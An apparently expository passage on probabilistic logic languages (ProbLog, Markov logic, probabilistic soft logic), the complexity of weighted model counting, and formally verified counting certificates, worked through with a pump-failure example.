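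Some selections of facts have no answer set. In Cozman and Mauá's example, a barber shaves exactly those villagers who don't shave themselves. Since the barber is also a villager, the rules imply that he shaves himself if he does not. According to *Optimal Probabilistic Answer Set Programming* (2026), the credal semantics is undefined if even one selection has no answer set, although replacing strict constraints with preferences can repair some of these programs.

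A program that ignored this condition could understate the risk. *Solving Decision Theory Problems with Probabilistic Answer Set Programming* (2024) points out that selections without an answer set count toward neither limit, so their probability is lost. If no selection had an answer set, both limits would be 0, and the pump would appear certain to keep running. A checker must therefore confirm that every selection has at least one answer set.

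### Markov logic

In Markov logic, the numbers in the text are not probabilities. Richardson and Domingos (2006), in *Markov logic networks*, attach a rule weight to each logical formula. A world that breaks a formula with a positive rule weight becomes less probable but remains possible. The probability of a world is

P(world) = exp(w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + …) / Z.

Here w₁ is the rule weight of the first formula and n₁ is the number of its instances that are true in that world. A rule about all pumps, for example, has one instance for each pump. The function exp raises *e*, about 2.718, to the power in the brackets, which gives the world's score. Z is the sum of the scores of all possible worlds, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. ProbLog doesn't need this step for the pump because the probabilities of its selections already add up to 1.

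Richardson and Domingos illustrate the formula with one rule about two statements. For the pump, the rule could be "if the seal is worn, the pump stops". If its rule weight is 2.197, the natural logarithm of 9, the three worlds that satisfy the rule each score 9, and the one that breaks it scores 1. The last two columns of the table show the effect of adding "the seal is worn" as a second formula, with rule weight −1.609.

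| Seal | Pump | Score, rule only | Probability | Score, both formulas | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| worn | stops | 9 | 0.321 | 1.8 | 0.09 |
| worn | runs | 1 | 0.036 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| sound | stops | 9 | 0.321 | 9 | 0.45 |
| sound | runs | 9 | 0.321 | 9 | 0.45 |
| **Z** | | 28 | | 20 | |

An engineer might choose this rule weight because odds of 9 to 1 correspond to 90%. If the seal is worn, the pump stops with probability 0.9. But the rule is true in three of the four worlds, so its probability is 27/28, or 0.964. Even with a weight of 0, the rule would have probability 0.75, because all four worlds would be equally likely. The model also gives a worn seal a probability of 0.36, although the engineer never entered a figure for that.

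The second formula corrects the probability of a worn seal to 0.1. Its rule weight is −1.609, a value that depends on the other formula. The odds of a worn seal are 1 to 9, but using the logarithm of 1/9, which is −2.197, as the rule weight would give a probability of 0.058. Adding the second formula also raises the probability of the rule from 0.964 to 0.99, although the rule's own weight stays the same.

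Richardson and Domingos explain that a rule's weight is the log odds between a world where the formula is true and one where it is false, "other things being equal". When formulas share statements, changing the truth of one often changes the truth of another, so this condition often fails. Bayesian networks avoid this problem because their numbers are conditional probabilities, but they cannot contain cycles.

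In both versions of the model, a pump with a sound seal stops half the time. In a ProbLog program containing only the rule that a worn seal stops the pump, a pump with a sound seal would never stop. The person who wrote the rule may have intended neither result. Markov logic settles what the rules leave open by using the maximum-entropy distribution, as Nilsson's method did. Richardson and Domingos point out that the probabilities of the formulas together determine all the rule weights. They recommend specifying how often each formula should hold and letting a program find the weights.

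A certificate could also include those probabilities, which for the pump would be 0.99 for the rule and 0.1 for the worn seal. An engineer could dispute either figure, and a checker could confirm that the rule weights reproduce both. The engineer would still need a reason to accept the maximum-entropy distribution.

Contradictions are also harder to notice in Markov logic. Any finite rule weights give a valid distribution, even if the formulas contradict each other. Richardson and Domingos see this as an advantage. They collected 96 formulas about a university department from four volunteers, and the combined set was inconsistent. In ordinary logic, that would have made every conclusion provable, but Markov logic could still use the set. A reader who wants to know whether the premises are consistent, however, needs a separate test.

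The basic version of Markov logic also assumes that different names refer to different things and that only the named things exist. Adding pumps can therefore change the probabilities even if the rule weights stay the same.

Fierens and colleagues show how to convert any ProbLog program without general rules into Markov logic. Unlike Markov logic, ProbLog can also express general definitions that refer to themselves, such as "There is a path from X to Y if there is a link from X to some Z and a path from Z to Y." *Weighted Rules under the Stable Model Semantics* (2026) describes a language that combines rule weights with answer sets and includes ProbLog as a special case.

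### Probabilistic soft logic

In probabilistic soft logic, a statement can be partly true. Bach, Broecheler and colleagues (2015), in *Hinge-Loss Markov Random Fields and Probabilistic Soft Logic*, give each statement a truth value between 0 and 1. If A has truth value *a* and B has truth value *b*, then:

- "not A" has truth value 1 − *a*.
- "A and B" has truth value *a* + *b* − 1, or 0 if that is negative.
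- "A or B" has truth value *a* + *b*, or 1 if that is more.

In Frisch and Haddawy's rules, the same formulas for "and" and "or" gave the lowest possible probability of "A and B" and the highest possible probability of "A or B". Here they give the truth value itself, and truth values do not follow the laws of probability. For example, if A has truth value 0.5, "A and A" has truth value 0, but the probability of "A and A" must equal that of A because the two statements are equivalent.

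Rules in probabilistic soft logic also have weights. The rule "if the seal is worn, the pump stops" is fully satisfied when "stops" is at least as true as "seal worn". Otherwise, its distance to satisfaction is the difference between the two. If "seal worn" has truth value 0.8 and "stops" has 0.5, the distance is 0.3. The penalty for a rule is its weight times this distance, or times the squared distance if the programmer prefers. The total penalty determines a probability density over all combinations of truth values, with a lower penalty giving a higher density.

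The program then looks for the combination with the lowest total penalty, which is the most probable state. This is a convex optimization problem, so a solution that no small change can improve is the best overall. Solving it is usually much easier than finding the most probable world in Markov logic. But the program outputs only the truth values in that one state, without adding up the probabilities of all the states in which the pump stops.

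Suppose one rule with weight 3 favours "not A" and another with weight 2 favours A. With unsquared distances, probabilistic soft logic minimises the penalty 3*a* + 2(1 − *a*), where *a* is the truth value of A, and so returns 0. Bach and colleagues note that such a result hides the conflict. With squared distances, it returns 2/(3 + 2), or 0.4. In Markov logic, the same two weights give A a probability of 0.27. Multiplying both weights by ten lowers the Markov logic probability to about 0.00005, but probabilistic soft logic still returns 0 or 0.4, because scaling both weights equally does not change which value of *a* minimises the penalty.

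The output may not be unique. Bach and colleagues describe two mutually exclusive possibilities, with evidence of strength 0.9 for one and 0.6 for the other. With unsquared distances, every truth value from 0.4 to 0.9 is equally good for the better-supported possibility, as long as the two values add up to 1, so two correct solvers could return different answers. Squared distances give a single solution, 0.65 and 0.35.

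Truth values make sense for things that come in degrees, such as how similar two documents are, how high a sensor reading is, or perhaps how worn a seal is. Whether the pump stopped this month is a yes-or-no question, and if probabilistic soft logic returns 0.22 for it, we have no reason to expect a stop in 22 out of a hundred months.

Bach and colleagues say that users can also treat the truth values as confidences or rankings, depending on the application. They also describe a program that converts the truth values into probabilities and uses these to set each statement to true or false at random. With a suitable conversion, the result satisfies on average at least three quarters of the total rule weight that the best possible world would satisfy. These probabilities help find a good world and are not estimates of how often the pump will stop.

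### What an outside reader can inspect

| Approach | Numbers in the text | Assumptions that are easy to miss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProbLog | Probabilities of facts, some of them conditional | The facts are independent and the rules list every cause | A probability |
| Credal semantics | Probabilities of facts, some of them conditional | The facts are independent and every selection has an answer set | An interval |
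| Markov logic | Rule weights, which determine probabilities only together | Maximum entropy fills the gaps and nothing exists beyond the things named | A probability |
| Probabilistic soft logic | Rule weights, whose ratios determine the result | Truth can come in degrees | Truth values in a most probable state |

ProbLog is the easiest of the three languages for an outsider to question, provided that the rules are readable and each fact appears only once. A reader could ask the electricity company whether 0.2 is a reasonable probability for a power cut, but nobody could say whether −1.609 is a reasonable rule weight for a worn seal without seeing the rest of the model.

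The producer of a ProbLog certificate could show the effect of the independence assumption by also reporting the interval entailed without it. For the five-line program, the certificate would give 0.224 and the interval [0.2, 0.3], which relies on the same three figures and the same list of causes.

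## Why computing the probability is hard

Suppose one power supply serves 100 pumps, each with its own seal and alarm. The model now has 201 basic statements and 2²⁰¹ possible worlds, too many to list. But the probability that at least one pump stops can still be calculated in one line. All the pumps keep running only if there is no power cut (0.8) and no pump has both a worn seal and a missed alarm (0.97 for each pump), so the answer is 1 − 0.8 × 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 0.96. For some other questions about 201 statements, no known method is much better than going through all the worlds.

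### From a question to a sum

Programs often answer such questions by weighted model counting, which means adding up the weights of all possible worlds in which a formula is true. For a ProbLog program, this takes four steps:

1. Fill in the individuals. A rule about every pump X becomes 100 rules, one for each pump.
2. Turn the rules into a formula. Since nothing else can stop a pump, each pump stops *if and only if* there is a power cut, or its seal is worn and the staff miss its alarm. (If rules refer to themselves in a circle, like those about the two smoking friends, the program has to remove the circle first.)
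3. Give each basic statement one weight for being true and another for being false, such as 0.2 and 0.8 for the power cut. "Stops" gets weight 1 either way, because the formula already determines whether it is true.
4. Add the query to the formula and sum the weights of the satisfying worlds.

With a single pump and the query "stops", five satisfying worlds remain, and their weights sum to 0.224. A conditional probability requires two counts, one for the query together with the evidence and one for the evidence alone, as Gribkoff, Van den Broeck and Suciu (2014) explain in *Understanding the Complexity of Lifted Inference and Asymmetric Weighted Model Counting*.

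Markov logic needs one more step, which *Symmetric Weighted First-Order Model Counting* (Beame, Gribkoff and colleagues, 2014) describes. In the earlier example, the rule "if the seal is worn, the pump stops" multiplied the score of any world that obeyed it by 9. To get the same effect, we add a new statement R, which has weight 1/8 if true and 1 if false, and require that either R is true or the rule holds. In a world that breaks the rule, R must be true, which contributes 1/8. In a world that obeys the rule, R can be true or false, which contributes 1/8 + 1 = 9/8, so the ratio is again 1 to 9.

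Filling in the individuals can itself take a lot of time and memory. A rule about three pumps at a time has a million instances when there are 100 pumps. Van den Broeck, Meert and Darwiche (2013) warn in *Skolemization for Weighted First-Order Model Counting* that the resulting formula may not fit into memory.

### How hard the sum is

If every basic statement has probability 0.5, all worlds have the same weight, and the probability of a formula is the number of worlds that satisfy it divided by the number of all worlds. A program that computes exact probabilities can therefore count the solutions of any logical formula, so the problem is #P-hard. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard, and Dan Roth published the stronger #P-hardness result in 1996. Both results apply to ProbLog, which can express any Bayesian network over true-or-false statements.

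This means that any exact program, however well written, will probably be too slow for some models. The result doesn't identify which ones.

An approximate answer would often be good enough, and it is easy to get when there is no evidence to condition on. A program can generate random worlds and count how often the query is true. About 26,500 worlds are enough to come within 0.01 of the right probability with 99% confidence, no matter how many statements there are. But Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximating a *conditional* probability is NP-hard, even if errors of almost 0.5 are allowed.

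A short argument shows why. Take any formula F about *n* statements, each with probability 0.5, and toss a fair coin. The evidence is that one of two things happened:

- The coin came up heads and F is true.
- The coin came up tails, and so did *n* + 10 other fair coins.

The probability of heads is 0 if no world satisfies F and more than 0.999 if at least one does, because a single such world makes heads at least 1,024 times as probable as tails. Even a very rough estimate of that probability would therefore show whether any world satisfies F. Random sampling fails here because the evidence can be so improbable that hardly any sampled world agrees with it.

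Sampling has also produced inaccurate estimates in real systems. Beame and colleagues report that two Markov logic systems, Alchemy and Tuffy, use a sampling method whose guarantees hold only if it draws satisfying worlds uniformly. The implementations use a faster routine that doesn't ensure this, and published work includes several examples of highly inaccurate estimates.

The difficulty also depends on the form of the rules. Cozman and Mauá classify how hard it is to decide whether a probability exceeds a given threshold for three kinds of program. In an acyclic program, no statement depends on itself. In a stratified program, a statement may depend on itself, but never through "not". The third kind allows a statement to depend on itself through "not", as in the insomnia program.

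| Program | No general rules | General rules, few individuals per statement | General rules, no such limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acyclic or stratified | PP | PP^NP | PEXP |
| Circles through "not", credal semantics | PP^NP | PP^(NP^NP) | unknown |
| Circles through "not", well-founded semantics | PP | PP^NP | PEXP |

PP is the class of yes-or-no versions of counting problems. PP^NP covers the same kind of problem when deciding whether a world belongs in the count can require solving an NP-complete problem. General rules can require this because a single rule may apply only if *some* combination of twenty pumps meets twenty conditions, so checking whether it applies in even one world requires a search. The credal semantics adds a search through the answer sets of every selection. PEXP allows exponentially more time than PP, and its hardest problems provably have no efficient method.

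The credal semantics requires every selection of facts to have an answer set. Cozman and Mauá also show that checking this, even without general rules, is as hard as answering any question of the form "for every X, is there a Y such that…?", a class of problems that most researchers believe is harder than NP.

### Circuits that reuse work

A program can avoid listing worlds by rewriting the formula so that its parts combine by simple arithmetic. "The pump stops" is equivalent to "there is a power cut, or there is no power cut and the seal is worn and the staff miss the alarm". The two sides of this "or" can't both be true, so their probabilities add. The parts joined by "and" have no statements in common, so their probabilities multiply. The probability that the pump stops is therefore 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.224.

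A formula rewritten in this way is a circuit of additions and multiplications. Van den Broeck and colleagues name two common types, d-DNNF and SDD. Building the circuit takes most of the computation, but once it is built, a user can change the numbers and get a new answer at once.

Circuits save the most computation when many worlds lead to the same remaining problem. Suppose an alert sounds if at least two of ten seals are worn. A program that checks the seals in order only has to track whether none, one, or at least two have been worn so far. It keeps at most three partial results after each seal instead of going through 1,024 worlds, and it computes a probability of 0.26 that the alert sounds.

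Common causes can also be cheap. If the staff shortages from the earlier program affect all 100 pumps at once, the program can treat short-staffed and fully staffed months separately, since the pumps are independent within each case once the power stays on. The probability that at least one pump stops is

1 − 0.8 × (0.2 × 0.79¹⁰⁰ + 0.8 × 0.99¹⁰⁰) ≈ 0.77.

This is well below the 0.96 for independent pumps, because failures cluster in the months with a shortage. But each additional common cause can double the number of cases.

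Some questions have no small circuit. Suppose *n* technicians look after *n* pumps, and each pairing of a technician with a pump has a weight. The permanent is the total weight of the worlds in which every technician has exactly one pump and every pump has exactly one technician. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic released a computer-checked proof that circuits for the permanent must grow faster than any polynomial in *n*, even if they can use subtraction. OpenAI released its own proof later the same day, according to Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

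This settles a question that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant posed in the 1970s, and it limits every compiler that produces such circuits. The limit applies to circuits that work for all weights. It is still unknown whether some other kind of program could solve #P problems in polynomial time, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow points out in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity.

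### Counting groups instead of individuals

The probability for the 100 independent pumps was easy to compute because the pumps are interchangeable. A program can work out 0.97 for one pump and raise it to the hundredth power. Methods that treat interchangeable individuals together are called lifted inference.

They can also help when the individuals affect each other. Van den Broeck and colleagues use the rule that friends of smokers smoke. If *k* of *n* people smoke, then no smoker can have a friend who doesn't, so *k*(*n* − *k*) of the *n*² possible friendships must be absent. The others may be present or absent. There are C(*n*, *k*) ways to choose *k* smokers from *n* people, so the number of satisfying worlds is the sum of

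C(*n*, *k*) × 2^(*n*² − *k*(*n* − *k*))

over all *k* from 0 to *n*. For two people, this gives 16 + 16 + 16 = 48 of the 64 worlds. For 100 people, the sum has 101 terms, although there are 10,100 basic statements. Existing propositional counters, which work on the formula with all individuals filled in, take exponential time on this problem.

*Faster Lifting for Ordered Domains with Predecessor Relations* (2025) defines an algorithm as domain-lifted if, for fixed rules, its running time is polynomial in the number of individuals (the domain size). Such an algorithm exists whenever the rules use at most two logical variables, such as X and Y. The individuals then fall into a fixed number of kinds, such as smokers and non-smokers. Once we know everybody's kind, each pair contributes a factor that doesn't depend on the other pairs, so the computation needs only the number of individuals of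 each kind.

Rules that contain "some" were an obstacle for lifted methods until Van den Broeck and colleagues found a way to remove the "some" with negative weights. Suppose that every pump must have some qualified technician. In a simplified version of their method, we add a statement A for each pump, with weight 1 if true and −1 if false, and the rule that A is true if any technician is qualified for that pump. If somebody is qualified, A must be true and contributes a factor of 1. If nobody is, A can be true or false, and 1 + (−1) = 0 removes that world from the sum. ProbLog rules often contain a hidden "some", so earlier lifted methods were of little use for them.

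A polynomial-time computation can still take a long time. *Complexity of Weighted First-Order Model Counting in the Two-Variable Fragment* (Tóth and Kuželka, 2024) gives a bound of about *n*^(*p* + 1) steps for *n* individuals of *p* possible kinds. For 100 individuals, the bound is 100 million steps with three kinds and 10⁴² steps with 20. Phrases such as "exactly five" also increase the exponent. This increase used to be exponential in the number in the phrase, but Tóth and Kuželka made it quadratic.

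The guarantee does not extend to sentences with three variables. Beame and colleagues constructed a three-variable sentence for which counting is #P₁-complete, which puts it among the hardest counting problems whose only input is a single number, here the number of individuals. Counting is easy for some other three-variable sentences, so a third variable means only that counting may be hard. The two-variable guarantee also requires the rules to stay fixed. If they can grow along with the domain, the problem is #P-complete even with two variables.

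### When the individuals differ

Real pumps have different ages and different probabilities of a worn seal. Gribkoff and colleagues study queries in which every fact has its own weight, as in a database of uncertain records. One of their examples asks whether some professor advises some student:

| Record | Probability |
|---|---|
| Anne is a professor | 0.9 |
| Charlie is a professor | 0.1 |
| Bob is a student | 0.5 |
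| Charlie is a student | 0.8 |
| Anne advises Bob | 0.7 |
| Bob advises Charlie | 0.1 |

Only Anne and Bob can satisfy the query, since Bob isn't a professor, so the answer is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.315. But computing the answer to this query is #P-hard as the database grows. It would be easy if all records of the same type had the same probability, because the program could then sum over the possible numbers of professors and students. For 100 people, that sum would have 101 × 101 terms.

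For some classes of queries, the probability of every query is either computable in polynomial time or #P-hard to compute. Gribkoff and colleagues describe an algorithm that examines the form of the query and either computes the probability in polynomial time or reports failure. Nilesh Dalvi and Dan Suciu had already shown that, for queries without "not", failure means that the problem is #P-hard. Gribkoff and colleagues prove the same for a class of two-variable queries that may contain "not", and conjecture it for a wider class. They also prove that no such division is possible for first-order logic as a whole.

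Small changes can move a query between easy and #P-hard. In one of the paper's examples, anyone who follows somebody tweets, and everybody follows every leader. These two rules imply that either everybody tweets or there are no leaders, and the algorithm uses this to split the query into easy parts. Without the negations in the underlying formula, the query would be #P-hard.

Evidence can make individuals differ even if they all start with the same probabilities. Suppose an engineer has inspected 30 of the 100 independent pumps and found 10 worn seals and 20 sound ones. There are now three groups, and the probability that at least one pump stops is

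1 − 0.8 × 0.7¹⁰ × 1²⁰ × 0.97⁷⁰ ≈ 0.997.

This is still easy, but evidence about relationships is harder to handle, because a full record of who is friends with whom may leave hardly any two people interchangeable. According to Beame and colleagues, lifted methods still work if the records have a simple enough pattern, as measured by a quantity called Boolean rank. Without such a pattern, collecting more data about individuals can make the calculation harder.

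### What recent counters can do

Kidambi, Singh and colleagues (2025) present a program called Gantry in *Towards Practical First-Order Model Counting*. It turns a sentence into equations that express the count for a domain in terms of counts for smaller domains, and translates the equations into a C++ program. They compared it with two other lifted counters, doubling the domain size until each program reached the one-hour time limit or ran out of memory or numerical precision.

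| Task | Gantry | FastWFOMC | ForcLift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friends of smokers smoke, and smokers get cancer | 8,192 | 1,024 | 16 |
| Functions from one set to another | 67,108,864 | 64 | 128 |
| One-to-one pairings of two sets | 4,096 | 64 | not possible |

The largest number in the table is largely due to the task, which counts the functions from a set of *n* things to another of the same size. That count has a simple formula, *n*ⁿ, even though Gantry's input for this task uses three variables. ForcLift was the fastest on the two tasks it could handle, but it stopped early because it can't represent counts of 2³¹ or more. All the tasks count worlds without weights, so they don't show how Gantry would perform on a large model with measured probabilities.

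*Weighted First Order Model Counting for Two-variable Logic* (2025) compares a lifted algorithm with two propositional counters, d4 and Ganak. On one formula, the lifted algorithm handled 2,000 individuals on a laptop, while the propositional counters reached a ten-minute limit with far fewer. A fixed order of events normally takes three variables to express, because the rules must include that if X comes before Y and Y before Z, then X comes before Z. *Weighted First-Order Model Counting over Ordered Domains* (2026) extends lifted inference to such orders, with a polynomial-time algorithm for two-variable rules combined with an order. The algorithm adds one individual at a time and keeps a running total for each possible way of dividing the individuals into kinds.

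### What the hardness results assume

Except for PEXP, these results show that a problem is at least as hard as others that nobody knows how to solve efficiently, but they don't prove that an efficient method is impossible. If P were equal to NP, Dagum and Luby's result would no longer be an obstacle. Whether P equals NP was still an open question on 3 December 2026, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026).

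The Exponential Time Hypothesis is a related assumption that satisfiability problems built from short clauses require exponential time in the worst case. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released a refutation, an algorithm that counts the solutions of such formulas in less than exponential time. Lower bounds that depend on the hypothesis are therefore no longer supported. The hardness results in this section don't depend on it, and the new algorithm doesn't contradict them because it still takes more than polynomial time.

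The algorithm has no practical use for counting either. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that it tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables or clauses, which is more than any computer could store. Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) predicts that no version of the algorithm will beat the search technique in ordinary satisfiability solvers. Aaronson's confidence that P differs from NP fell from 97% to 95% after the refutation, then rose to 96% after the proof about the permanent.

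Hardness results describe the worst case, and typical problems can be much easier. Computational Complexity's *Does Programming Help You Understand Complexity?* (2026) observes that people now rarely meet a satisfiability problem they can't solve unless they go looking for a hard one. This may not hold for counting problems, because a satisfiability solver can stop at the first solution, while a program that counts solutions has to account for all of them.

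The producer of a certificate also chooses the model and can make the count easier by leaving out connections between individuals. With 100 pumps, leaving out the shared staff shortage changes the answer from 0.77 to 0.96.

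## Checking the calculation without repeating it

Even if a certificate's producer has left nothing out of the model, the checker may lack the time or memory to repeat the count, in which case it needs another way to confirm the total.

A lower bound can be easy to check. The pump's lower bound of 0.2, for example, comes from the worlds with a power cut. Confirming that the probability is exactly 0.224 may take a long proof, because the checker also has to know which other worlds belong in the total and that none are missing.

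Even a total of zero can be hard to prove. *Knowledge compilation languages as proof systems* (2019) cites Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow's result that, unless NP = coNP, no proof system has a short certificate for every formula without a satisfying world. Most computer scientists doubt that NP = coNP, which would mean that if the "yes" answers to a kind of question all have short certificates, the "no" answers do too.

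Other totals are probably harder to certify. *Proof Systems That Tightly Characterise Model Counting Algorithms* (Beyersdorff, Hoffmann and Kasche, 2026) cites Seinosuke Toda's 1991 theorem, which implies that a program able to count satisfying worlds could also answer questions of the form "for every X, is there a Y such that…?", with any fixed number of alternations between "for every" and "there is". If every exact count had a short certificate, so would the answers to all these questions. But particular counts can still have short certificates.

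### A circuit and a proof

Bryant, Nawrocki and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Knowledge Compilation with Application to Formally Verified Model Counting*, present a certificate format called CPOG. It contains a circuit of the kind described in the previous section and a proof that the circuit and the formula are true in the same worlds. The formula has to be a list of clauses, each of which joins statements or their negations with "or". For "the pump stops", two clauses are enough:

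- There is a power cut or the seal is worn.
- There is a power cut or the staff miss the alarm.

The circuit is "power cut, or no power cut and seal worn and alarm missed", which gives 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.224. A checker must make three checks, which *count-catcher* (Fichte and Szeider, 2026) calls the validity, forward and reverse checks.

The validity check confirms that the parts of every "and" have no statements in common and that the two sides of every "or" exclude each other, as they do in the pump's circuit. (Multiplying also relies on the premise that the three facts are independent, which no inspection of the circuit can test.)

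The forward check shows that the circuit includes every world in which the pump stops. Suppose both clauses hold in some world where the circuit is false. Then there is no power cut, because a power cut would make the circuit true. Without a power cut, the first clause requires a worn seal and the second requires a missed alarm. Together these make the other side of the circuit true, so the circuit is true, which contradicts the assumption. The certificate lists the clauses in the order the checker should use them, so the checker doesn't have to search for the argument.

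The reverse check shows that the circuit includes no other worlds. In Fichte and Szeider's version, the checker works up through the circuit for each clause. A basic statement guarantees the clause if the clause contains it. An "and" guarantees the clause if at least one of its parts does, and an "or" only if both sides do. "Power cut" occurs in both clauses, so it guarantees both. On the other side of the circuit, "seal worn" guarantees one clause and "alarm missed" guarantees the other, so the whole circuit guarantees both.

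Each of these wrong circuits would pass two of the checks and fail the third:

| Circuit for "the pump stops" | Result | Failed check |
|---|---|---|
| Power cut | 0.2 | Forward, because a worn seal and a missed alarm also stop the pump |
| Power cut, or no power cut and seal worn | 0.28 | Reverse, because the staff may hear the alarm |
| Power cut, or seal worn and alarm missed | 0.23 | Validity, because both sides can be true |

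The last circuit is true in exactly the right worlds, but the addition counts the worlds with all three faults twice.

The certificate can stay small even when the number of possible worlds is enormous. The 100 pumps that share a power supply have 2²⁰¹ possible worlds, but the statement that all of them keep running takes only 101 clauses. One clause excludes a power cut, and each of the others requires that a particular pump has a sound seal or that the staff hear its alarm. A circuit with 201 operations computes the statement's probability as 0.8 × 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 0.038. The certificate grows in proportion to the number of pumps.

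### How much work the proofs take

Bryant and colleagues tested CPOG on 180 formulas from the 2022 Model Counting Competition. D4, a program that turns formulas into circuits, finished 123 of them within 4,000 seconds each, and the researchers produced and checked complete proofs for 111 of these. Some proof files exceeded 150 gigabytes. In the median case, generating and checking the proof took 12.5 times as long as building the circuit.

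Checking a certificate may therefore take longer than repeating the count with D4, but the checker would catch any mistake in D4's code that a second run would repeat.

The reverse check is fast, taking time at most polynomial in the size of the formula and the circuit. The forward check can be slow because the proof generator may have to call a satisfiability solver many times. For seven more formulas, Bryant and colleagues could complete only the reverse check. This still proves that the true probability is at least the circuit's result, because a valid circuit that passes the reverse check may omit correct worlds but includes no incorrect ones.

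For a ProbLog program, two such lower bounds can establish an exact probability. The circuit for "the pump keeps running" is "no power cut, and either the seal is sound or it is worn and the staff hear the alarm", which gives 0.8 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.776. If both circuits pass the validity and reverse checks, the pump stops with probability at least 0.224 and keeps running with probability at least 0.776. These bounds add to 1, so neither probability can be higher, and the checker can skip the forward check. This works whenever the producer can find manageable circuits for both a statement and its negation.

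The MICE proof format has a different limit. Each line of a MICE proof gives the number of worlds that satisfy part of the formula under certain assumptions, and the rules combine these lines. Beyersdorff and colleagues prove that MICE needs exponentially long proofs for some formulas that a common type of counter can handle quickly. The counter stores the subproblems it has solved and detects when one comes up again, but MICE has no rule for this.

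When Beyersdorff and colleagues add such a rule, the length of the shortest proof and the running time of the fastest run differ at most polynomially. A producer who has counted with a program of this type can therefore supply a proof that isn't vastly longer than the run. If a formula has no short proof in this format, no strategy will make such a program fast. According to Fichte and Szeider, CPOG can simulate the original MICE and has exponentially shorter proofs for some formulas.

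### Counts as Lean theorems

Bryant and colleagues used Lean to verify a checker for CPOG. The checker reads a file and prints a number, and its correctness theorem covers the computation between those two steps. Fichte and Szeider's tool, count-catcher, instead produces a Lean theorem stating that a formula has exactly *N* satisfying worlds. Other Lean proofs can use that theorem.

Fichte and Szeider turned 96 of the same 180 competition formulas into theorems. D4 ran out of time on 57, the proof generator failed on 26, and Lean ran out of time on one. The checker didn't reject any certificate it received. In the median case, D4 took 3.5 seconds, generating the certificate took 30.3 seconds, and the Lean process took 15.7 seconds. Giving the generator more time raised the number of theorems to 104.

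Fichte and Szeider's largest example counts the Latin squares of order 8, which are 8-by-8 grids in which each of eight symbols appears exactly once in every row and column. There are 108,776,032,459,082,956,800 of them. Fichte and Szeider divided the problem into 737 counts, whose certificates take up 7.9 terabytes, and Lean took 90 hours to check them and combine the results.

The user has to add an encoding lemma, a proof that the formula's satisfying worlds correspond one to one to the objects of interest. For Latin squares, the program that writes the formula and the lemmas about it take up 983 lines of Lean. The reader can then ignore the formula and only has to check the two-line definition of a Latin square.

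### Faults in the checkers

Bryant and colleagues ran D4 thousands of times and never saw it produce a wrong result. They did find a fault in CD4, an earlier system for checking D4. CD4 used a program from ordinary satisfiability solving that accepts new clauses even if they exclude some of a formula's satisfying worlds, as long as at least one remains if there was one before. Such clauses don't change whether a satisfying world exists, but they can change the number of satisfying worlds.

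One of their examples also applies to the pump. Six of the eight worlds satisfy the clause "power cut or seal worn". The program would also accept the clause "alarm missed or seal sound", because any world that violates it would satisfy it if "alarm heard" were changed to "alarm missed". But only four worlds satisfy both clauses. Bryant and colleagues confirmed that a faulty or dishonest version of CD4 could use this to get a wrong circuit past the checks. They fixed this by allowing only new clauses that follow from the existing ones.

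CPOG's own rules also needed a correction. A certificate may use only the definitions of the circuit's parts to prove that the two sides of an "or" exclude each other. While verifying the rules in Lean, Bryant and colleagues discovered that a producer could exploit the format if it also allowed the formula's clauses in that proof.

Fichte and Szeider ran CPOG's two checkers on 91 certificates and found another fault. The unverified checker, written in C for speed, reported a wrong count for 7 of them. In one case it gave 8,281,581,627,129,036,755 instead of 8,281,581,627,129,350,099. That error is less than one part in ten trillion, too small to matter for a pump.

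The program removes factors of 2 and 5 from its numbers. It used only the last nine digits to decide how many to remove, and nine digits can't show whether a number is divisible by 2¹⁰. After Fichte and Szeider changed one line, the checker gave the right count on every certificate they retested. Bryant and colleagues had used the unverified checker for their 111 formulas, so some of their counts may have been wrong. The fault doesn't affect how the checker compares formulas with circuits, so it gives no reason to doubt the circuits.

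The verified checker gave the right count on all 91 certificates. However, Fichte and Szeider found that its archived build depended on two unproved lemmas from a library, and wrote proofs that removed this dependence.

A reader of a count-catcher theorem still has to trust Lean's kernel, compiler and runtime. For speed, Lean runs the checks as compiled code and adds an axiom stating that the code returned "true". The theorem about Latin squares of order 8 depends on 1,474 such axioms. The kernel can do the checks without compiled code only for tiny cases. When counting the ways to cover a 4-by-4 board with dominoes, the kernel alone took 24 seconds instead of 16 milliseconds, and for a 6-by-6 board it ran out of memory at 64 gigabytes.

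CPOG's verified checker relies on the same parts of Lean. The code that reads the input is also unverified, but the checker can print the formula it has read for the user to compare with the original file.

### Weights and rounding

For the pump, count-catcher would prove that five of the eight worlds satisfy the formula. This count gives the probability only if every basic statement is as likely to be true as false. Fichte and Szeider ignored the weights that came with some of the competition formulas, and they write that weighted counts would require a different validity check and a different theorem. CPOG's verified checker handles weights. Bryant and colleagues proved in Lean that one pass through a valid circuit gives the correct weighted total, so the checker can certify 0.224 for the pump's formula and weights.

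A producer can also express some weights as a count. Suppose we replace the power cut with a number from 1 to 10 and count 1 or 2 as a cut. If we do the same for the seal, using one of the ten numbers, and for the alarm, using three, there are 1,000 equally likely combinations, and the pump stops in 224 of them. This makes the formula larger, since each number from 1 to 10 takes four true-or-false statements to represent, and more precise probabilities take more.

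Computing weighted totals can also introduce rounding errors. Exact arithmetic avoids them, but the results can be very long. One of Bryant and colleagues' weighted totals has 260,909 decimal digits. Ordinary programs use floating-point numbers, which keep about 16 digits and can't represent extremely large or small values. Bryant (2025), in *Numerical Considerations in Weighted Model Counting*, ran 1,000 calculations this way, and 628 failed. In 419 of them the number became too large, and in 209 it became so small that the computer replaced it with zero, which could lead a program to report that a rare accident is impossible.

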